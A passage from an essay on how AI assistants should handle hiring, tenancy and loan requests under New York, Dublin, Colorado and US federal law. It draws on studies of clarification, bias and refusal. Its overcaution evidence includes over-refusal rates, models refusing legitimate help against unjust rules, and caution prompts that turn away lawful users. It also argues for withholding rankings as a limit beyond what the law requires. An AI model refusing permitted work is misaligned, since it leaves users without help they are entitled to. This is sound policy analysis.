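Weak enforcement also supports critics of automated compliance. O'Keefe and colleagues report the concern that automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. It could also give rarely enforced rules an effect legislators never intended. If the leading assistants refused to produce any unaudited ranking of candidates for a New York job, they would enforce Local Law 144 far more thoroughly than the city ever has, and employers would get no hearing.

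Assistants would also have to choose between readings of unsettled law. If a manager asks whether Illinois employers must notify job applicants, an assistant that reads the law literally might say no, while one that considers the law's purpose might say yes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict what a court would do, but no court appears to have settled this question. An honest assistant would tell the manager that the answer is uncertain.

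### Duties that fall on employers and lenders

Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow the law "as if such systems were human actors". This works for their examples of fraud and copyright, since lying to sell a product is as wrong for a program as for a person. It gives the wrong result for rules about automation. If a human temp had ranked the forty CVs and chosen the thirty rejections, Article 22 would not apply and New York would not require an audit. An assistant that followed the rules for humans would therefore treat its own ranking as lawful when the law restricts it for being automated.

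An assistant is better compared to an employee who operates the software. An employee who knows that New York requires an audit, and runs the unaudited tool anyway, helps the employer break the law, even though the duty is the employer's. The idea of refusing illegal orders fits this comparison, but to apply it the assistant must still know what the employer has done and will do.

| Duty | When the employer or lender must meet it | What a law-following assistant could do |
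|---|---|---|
| No solely automated rejections, in Dublin | When it makes the decision | Decline to send rejections that nobody has reviewed |
| Bias audit and notice, in New York City | Before it uses the tool | Ask whether the employer has done both, without being able to verify the answer |
| Adverse action notice, in US lending | Normally within 30 days of a complete application | Draft the notice, without knowing whether the lender will send it |
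| Keeping records, in California | For four years | Remind the user to save the chat |

Refusal suits the ban on automated rejections because the agent's own action would complete the breach. It suits the lending rule badly because the lender has done nothing wrong when the loan officer asks for an assessment, and may well send a proper notice later. Refusing to assess the borrower in case the lender doesn't send one would penalise every lender that complies. For duties like this, law-following has to mean helping the user comply, for instance by recording the reasons for a decision while the officer still knows them.

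Kolt and colleagues also discuss changing the law to impose duties directly on AI systems. That would solve little here, because a chatbot cannot hire an independent auditor or give an applicant a fresh hearing. The employer would still have to do both.

They also leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should determine the jurisdiction. If users decided, the manager could say "apply Texas law" regardless of the facts. An assistant could accept facts from the manager, such as which office is hiring, without letting the manager choose which law applies.

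### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

An assistant also has to keep up with changes in the law, and the US federal government has been trying for a year to curb state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, whose states could lose some federal broadband funding. It also called for legislation to override conflicting state laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI, but not for laws on hiring.

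An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The commerce argument is the American version of the complaint about exported law, since the order accuses states of regulating beyond their borders. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling makes that argument harder, because the Court held that affecting farms in other states was not enough by itself to strike down a California pork law. The argument would be especially weak against Local Law 144, which covers jobs attached to offices in the city.

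The first target was Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, saying that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 without ruling the law invalid, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general had jointly asked to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law. The legislature changed it in May, before any court had decided the dispute.

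The Federal Trade Commission's draft *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's revised Act. EPIC replied that the agency lacks the power to pre-empt state law and had not shown that complying with such a law deceives anyone.

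Even if the agency's theory is right, it would not apply to most of Colorado's new duties, because telling an applicant that an assistant scored their CV, or having a person reconsider the rejection, does not change the score. The theory matters more for an assistant that adjusts its rankings to satisfy a state's discrimination law without saying so. The draft accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception, so the assistant would be safer telling the manager about any adjustment.

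Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. The leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do much less than the executive order sought. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but only for catastrophic risks, defined by thresholds such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. It expressly lets states regulate those who use AI, including through civil rights and privacy law. New York's bias audits, Illinois's notices and California's limits on dismissal by software would therefore remain in force. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action.

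Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed on 19 November that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the proposal and notes that someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

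The federal campaign has probably had more effect on legislators than on existing laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband funding led Virginia lawmakers to hold back, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for the list. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 a year earlier, but found a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection". More of the new laws concerned matters such as companion chatbots and data centres.

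As of December 2026, employers must still obey the state and city laws in force, even if the White House opposes them. A model that relies on its training may get the law wrong. One trained on documents from 2025 might tell a Denver manager about a duty of reasonable care that never took effect, or tell a London manager that the old Article 22 still applies. Kolt and colleagues propose giving AI systems regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction. Without such a database, an assistant should check the current law before it refuses a request on legal grounds, and tell the user how recent its information is.

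## Recognising a restricted decision and choosing a response

An assistant with an up-to-date legal database still has to recognise when to use it, and "score these CVs" looks much like any other request to sort documents. No law prescribes what a general assistant should then tell the manager. The legal duties fall mostly on the employer, so the best reply is a matter of judgment on which AI companies could reasonably disagree.

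### The signs and how far to trust them

Five signs suggest a restricted decision: the request concerns an identifiable person; a job, loan or home is at stake; the user wants a verdict, score or ranking; the user submits many cases at once; and there is no sign that a person will decide. The request about the forty CVs has all five.

The first three signs are the most useful for spotting a restricted decision, because the law rarely applies if any of them is missing and the assistant can usually see them in the text. A question about what bookkeepers earn doesn't concern an identifiable person, and a ranking of forty restaurants doesn't affect anyone's housing. The third sign, a request for a verdict, is a little less reliable, because a manager can ask only for a table of qualifications and then hide everyone without a degree.

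Article 22 of the GDPR protects a single applicant as fully as it protects forty, so the number of cases matters less than it seems to. But the number is a clue to whether anyone will read the applications. At five minutes each, forty CVs take 200 minutes, which a manager might well spend, but nobody filling one vacancy will read 10,000.

The most important legal question is often whether a person will make the decision, but the assistant cannot observe this and the user can easily misstate it. Users can also disguise some other signs of a restricted decision, by calling real CVs fictional or pasting them into separate chats. An instruction to email thirty real addresses is harder to disguise. Innocent requests can also show every sign, as when a lecturer invents forty CVs for a class exercise.

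For the forty CVs, the most useful question is "Will someone read every CV before you reject anyone?" It is harder to answer wrongly by accident than a question about who makes the final decision. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters, 14 of whom used ChatGPT, and found that the recruiters overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions. Yet one moved candidates forward "almost blindly" once an AI agent had approved them, and another saw no need to double-check whom a filter had removed. Both could sincerely have said that they made the final decision.

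If the manager in Dublin answers "no", rejecting the thirty would breach Article 22. A truthful "yes" removes that problem, but a New York employer might still need a bias audit, which can depend on how much weight the employer gives the score. A false "yes" protects nobody, and it would remain in the chat history for a later dispute.

### Making a model list the facts it lacks

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a model identify missing facts when it judges whether something is legal. The method divides a law into small provisions at four levels: the law's scope, special conditions, ordinary provisions and general principles. For the GDPR, the model reads a description of a case and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision. Each "not sure" marks a missing fact. Fixed rules then combine the answers, with higher levels overriding lower ones.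 For the EU AI Act, the model answers ten multiple-choice questions, most of which include "none of the above" as an option.

The researchers tested the method on 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases. The table shows the percentage of cases that each selected model judged correctly.

| Model | AI Act, asked directly | AI Act, with ContextLens | GDPR, asked directly | GDPR, with ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
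| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 |

ContextLens raised all five models' scores on the AI Act but lowered them on the GDPR, though only slightly for GPT-4o-mini. The GDPR scores are also less impressive than they look, because 478 of the 628 cases were violations, so a model that called every case unlawful would have scored 76%.

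Reasoning models lost the most on the GDPR, partly because they marked more facts as unknown. ContextLens treats a case as prohibited unless it can confirm a legal basis for permitting it. In one case, Microsoft told users about a privacy policy update that clarified existing practices. The dataset labels this lawful, but Gemini 2.5 Flash could not confirm any legal basis, so the rules returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues defend this default because they consider permitting a violation worse than flagging a lawful case, and they expect a person to examine flagged cases. An assistant that refused whenever it could not confirm a legal basis would turn away managers whose plans are lawful.

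The lists of missing facts may be more useful than the verdicts. The three models in the study found missing facts in nearly every case, usually about five to seven. Two graduate students with legal training reviewed a sample of these findings and almost always agreed with them. But the models agreed only weakly with each other about the GDPR cases (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a manager might get different questions from different assistants.

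ContextLens assumes that the case description contains all the information available, so it cannot question the user. A chat assistant can, but few managers would answer seven questions to get one table, so it should ask about a missing fact only if the answer could change its reply. It should ask which office is hiring, for example, but not whether the forty applicants consented to automation, because consent is such a weak basis in hiring that the assistant should recommend reading the CVs either way.

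A model may detect that information is missing and still not ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on factual questions, some of them ambiguous, such as when a television programme starts, with no country given. Most models identified well over half of the ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When simply asked the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding background documents made them ask even less often. Forty pasted CVs might have the same effect by making a request look complete, though the study used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

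A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, can make the model more likely to ask for clarification. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with different system prompts. Prompts that told the models to clarify raised the share of responses seeking clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%. Both figures are far above Su and Cardie's, perhaps because many of the requests were harmful or looked suspicious. The increase is more informative than the exact percentages, because a small model labelled the responses and agreed with a human checker on only 69% of a sample.

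A standing instruction to be cautious is less promising. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones separately from its general readiness to refuse, and found that system prompts mostly changed the readiness. Their averages imply that switching from prompts that encourage answering to ones that encourage refusing would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. If the same holds for hiring, an AI company that tells its assistant to "be careful with recruitment" would stop some unlawful rankings but also turn away more users with lawful requests, without making the assistant any better at telling the two apart.

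### Six possible responses

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it trains its models because allowing only full help or refusal can work badly when a user's intent is unclear. OpenAI was discussing fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but the manager's intent is unclear too. An assistant has at least six options.

| Response to the forty CVs | Who gains | Who bears the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
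| Help fully: rank all forty | The manager, who saves hours | Applicants whom the assistant misjudges | Nobody reads the low-ranked CVs |
| Help with a notice: rank them and mention the likely legal duties | A manager who did not know about the duties | Managers to whom the notice does not apply | The manager ignores it, or it is too general to act on |
| Ask: find out who will read the CVs and which office is hiring | Applicants, and managers with lawful plans | Every manager who has to answer | The manager lies or does not know |
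| Restructure: set out the evidence for each job requirement, without a ranking | Applicants, and a manager who wants to judge personally | The manager, who has more to read | The table misses something, or the manager filters it mechanically |
| Decline one part: do the table but refuse to name thirty people to reject | Applicants | A manager who would have reviewed the list properly | The manager gets the list from another tool |
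| Decline everything | Applicants, if the manager then reads the CVs | Managers with lawful requests | The manager goes elsewhere or rejects people on a hunch |

Restructuring, which often looks like the best compromise, depends on an accurate table. Roy and colleagues had models check CVs against a list of qualifications after removing three required ones. Detection rates for the removals ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while all the models reliably noticed added qualifications. When a table shows that an applicant has a required qualification, a manager should therefore trust it less than its neat layout suggests and check the quoted evidence.

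The table can also influence the manager. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of recruitment because it often writes the job requirements and scoring criteria before anyone evaluates a candidate. If the assistant invents the requirements, it keeps much of its influence even when it doesn't rank the candidates. It should take the requirements from the manager or the job advertisement, and label any that it suggests itself.

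When the assistant declines part of a request, it should say so. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate ways of handling potentially harmful requests. Replies that gave only general information reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But the researchers had deliberately made those replies vague and left out any statement that the model was refusing. A vague reply might be harmless when someone asks for old jokes, but a manager who receives a deliberately incomplete assessment of CVs could mistake it for a full one and reject people because of it.

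### The cost of refusing and the cost of helping

Refusals affect small employers most. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce advises small firms that AI can screen applications and list the top candidates. If an assistant refuses to help, a large company can use its recruiters, but the owner of a repair shop may have only the evening to review applications.

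The refusal could help the applicants if the owner then reads the CVs. But the owner might instead choose by instinct, as some recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study did when they no longer trusted AI-polished applications, or paste the CVs into a less careful assistant. The owner could also switch to a better tool. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports that JEV, a model built for making decisions, predicted about as well as leading general models in recruitment screening, gave more consistent results and cost up to 67 times less. But someone filling one vacancy is unlikely to buy and audit a specialised tool.

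In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Those refusals were about missing or conflicting information, so people may react differently to a legal objection. Still, if an assistant refuses half of all recruitment requests, good explanations probably won't restore users' satisfaction.

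The decision also affects thirty people who will never see the conversation. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames linked to protected Indian castes and tribes, but individual scores could differ sharply. One model gave otherwise identical CVs 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, even the most consistent of the models released since 2024 gave the two candidates different answers in 547 of 24,024 pairs that differed only in name. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) identifies another irrelevant influence, the applicant's choice of writing tool.

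Ten people get interviews whoever chooses, so counting all thirty rejections would exaggerate the harm. If a careful reader would have picked seven of the assistant's ten, three people lose an interview because of the ranking and three others gain one. The three who lose out may have been better qualified, and they have no way to find out what happened. If the assistant refuses instead, the manager knows about the refusal and can respond to it. That difference is a reason to give the applicants' interests considerable weight when the facts are unclear.

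Looking risky is not enough to justify refusing a request. An assistant can refuse fewer lawful requests without accepting more harmful ones. OpenAI tested two versions of Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. The newer version had an over-refusal rate of 0.13, down from 0.30, and refused harmful tasks at least as often as the older one. As a matter of judgment, an assistant should usually restructure an unclear recruitment request, ask a question when the answer matters, and refuse completely only when a user reveals an unlawful plan.

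### The forty CVs

The best reply starts the useful work and asks for the missing details. The assistant could set out the evidence in each CV for every requirement in the job advertisement, in random order, then ask which office is hiring and whether someone will read all forty CVs before the manager rejects anyone. It should hold back the list of thirty until the manager answers. This gives the manager immediate help without letting applicants be rejected merely because nobody mentioned a review.

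This goes further than the law. Article 22 restricts the employer's decision but does not forbid an assistant to produce a ranking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also permit rankings with proper human review, so a manager could fairly complain that the assistant presumes bad conduct. The manager might also reasonably want a ranking to catch mistakes in their own reading of the CVs. But the manager can confirm in seconds that someone will read every CV, and the assistant can then provide scores as a check.

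If the manager has already read the CVs and chosen ten people, the assistant can compare that choice with the job requirements straight away. If the job belongs to a New York City office, the assistant should warn that scoring candidates may require an audit and notice even when a person reads every CV. If a manager in Dublin replies that nobody has time to read the other thirty CVs, the assistant should decline to name the people to reject and offer to help speed up the reading.

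The assistant should reply in much the same way to a firm whose only office is in Austin, but give a different reason. Rejecting applications that no one has read is not in itself illegal in Texas, but the usage policies still call for human involvement. The assistant should cite those policies and not suggest that the manager is about to break the law.

### A landlord choosing among three tenants

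An American landlord pastes in three applications for a flat at $1,800 a month and asks who would be "the least trouble". The landlord requires an income of three times the rent, which is $5,400 a month. The applicants earn $5,400, $5,900 and $7,000 a month, and the one earning $5,900 has two children.

The assistant should apply that rule to all three applicants and report that they all qualify. It should decline to guess which of them would be trouble, and could suggest offering the flat to whoever applied first. The landlord can easily read three applications, so the greater danger here is discrimination. The Fair Housing Act generally forbids landlords to count an applicant's children against them, whether or not they use software. A model asked to predict "trouble" might count the children against an applicant, and its answer might not show it.

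A landlord could object that the order of application doesn't predict who will pay, and that a missed rent payment hurts a landlord with one flat far more than it hurts a large company. That is a fair reason to let the landlord choose a different criterion. If the landlord prefers the applicant with the highest income, the assistant can apply that criterion consistently, while pointing out that income rules can disadvantage people with housing vouchers.

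If the landlord also uses a tenant-screening company's report and rejects an applicant because it shows an eviction, the assistant should offer to draft the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, because a landlord with one flat may not know about this rule.

### A one-word answer on a loan

An employee of an American credit union pastes a car loan application into an AI assistant and asks it to answer only "approve" or "deny". The applicant earns $3,800 a month and pays $1,300 a month on existing debts. The new loan would add $260, bringing total monthly debt payments to $1,560, or 41% of income.

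The assistant should do the arithmetic, ask for the credit union's written lending rules and show whether the application meets each one. It should not give a verdict based on its own impression of the file. A bare "deny" would not give the specific reasons the credit union owes a refused applicant, and any reasons the assistant gives afterwards, if asked, may not be the true ones.

The assistant has reason to withhold a one-word decision on the loan because nobody has tested this prompt, whereas a lender can test a credit score against years of repayments. If the rules are clear, applying them also takes the assistant little time. This may still seem fussy to the employee, who is a trained professional and whose applicant may need the car by Monday. Lenders have also long used automated scores, and American law does not require a human to approve or refuse a loan.

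Suppose the credit union's limit is 43% of income. The application meets that limit. If the existing debts were $1,450, the total would be $1,710, or 45% of income, and the application would fail. The assistant can report either result plainly because the credit union chose the rule. The employee still has to check the figures and whether the credit union allows exceptions.

### An agent told to send the rejections

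The manager now gives an agent access to the company's email and tells it to rank the forty applicants and reject the bottom thirty. A mistake here matters more than it would in a chat, where the manager could ignore a bad ranking, because no one can unsend the rejection emails.

When OpenAI introduced Operator in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to decline high-stakes decisions, such as one about a job application, and to ask for approval before sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a successor that combines Operator with a research tool, can connect to services such as Google Drive and builds on Operator's safeguards. Here the agent should get approval for the decision as well as the email. It should prepare the evidence and unsent drafts, then ask the manager to read each applicant's CV and decide. In Dublin, sending the emails without that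 review would complete an unlawful rejection, so the agent should refuse to send them.

Confirmation can make matters worse if it becomes a formality, because the software may record one click on "approve all" as thirty human approvals. The agent should therefore not record that click as a review. Requiring separate approvals would slow the manager down without proving that anyone read the CVs, so it helps only if the manager is willing to read them.

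If the manager instead read all forty CVs and personally chose the thirty, the agent should check that the names match the addresses, show the final list once and send the emails after approval. If the work runs overnight and nobody can answer, the agent should leave the drafts until morning, which delays the emails by a few hours at most.

### A rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision

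A job applicant in Dublin is rejected at two in the morning, eleven minutes after applying, and asks an assistant for help. The assistant should help fully, because the user is the person affected by the decision and wants to use the protections the law provides. A crude filter might treat the request as risky because it involves a real person, a job and an automated decision.

The assistant can draft a letter asking the employer what data it used, whether software made the decision and whether anyone read the application. Under the GDPR, the employer must normally respond within a month. If the decision was solely automated, the applicant can also ask for meaningful information about how the employer reached it and for a person to reconsider it. The assistant should explain that a rejection after eleven minutes suggests automation but doesn't prove it.

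Suppose the rejection email also says that candidates may not ask about the decision. This instruction does not cancel the applicant's legal rights, but some models might defer to it. Pattison and Manuali (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models often discussed the reasons against a rule and then declined anyway. An assistant that did this here would be deferring to the employer's wording and leaving the applicant without help.

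If assistants make complaint letters easy to write, a small employer could receive dozens of weak complaints after one vacancy. Confident but mistaken legal advice could also harm the applicant. In the United States, the deadline for a federal job discrimination charge is generally 180 or 300 days, depending on the place, and an assistant that gives the wrong one could cause someone to lose a valid claim. The assistant should still write the letter, but it should make sure the letter is accurate, check deadlines against an official source, and recommend an adviser when much is at stake.

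If the Austin firm were the only employer involved, the applicant would probably have no right to an explanation of the ranking. The assistant could still write a polite request for one and explain how discrimination law might apply. If the applicant wanted to invent two years of payroll experience for the next application, the assistant should decline that part and keep helping with the letter.

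### Safeguards outside the conversation

Better replies help only when the user cooperates, because the assistant cannot carry out the employer's legal duties or tell whether the manager has opened another chat to get the list it declined to provide.

Some safeguards belong in the software around the model. Roy and colleagues rely on that software to verify users' identities and enforce permissions for later actions. It could stop an agent from sending rejections until an authorised person has decided, which is more dependable than an instruction the model may not follow. It could also save the prompt, the model version and the order of the CVs so that an employer can later investigate a disputed score.

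The employer has to choose the job requirements, give the reviewer enough time, send any required notices and arrange audits. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* recommends that organisations using AI for screening test it on their own applicants, repeat the tests whenever the model changes and keep people overseeing it. Its bias tests covered 572 English CVs and eleven occupations but not disability or religion, so they could not replace an employer's audit.

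These safeguards don't cover a manager who uses a personal account without telling anyone. An employer that wants them to work should therefore tell staff which assistant they may use for hiring and what they must do before rejecting anyone with its help.
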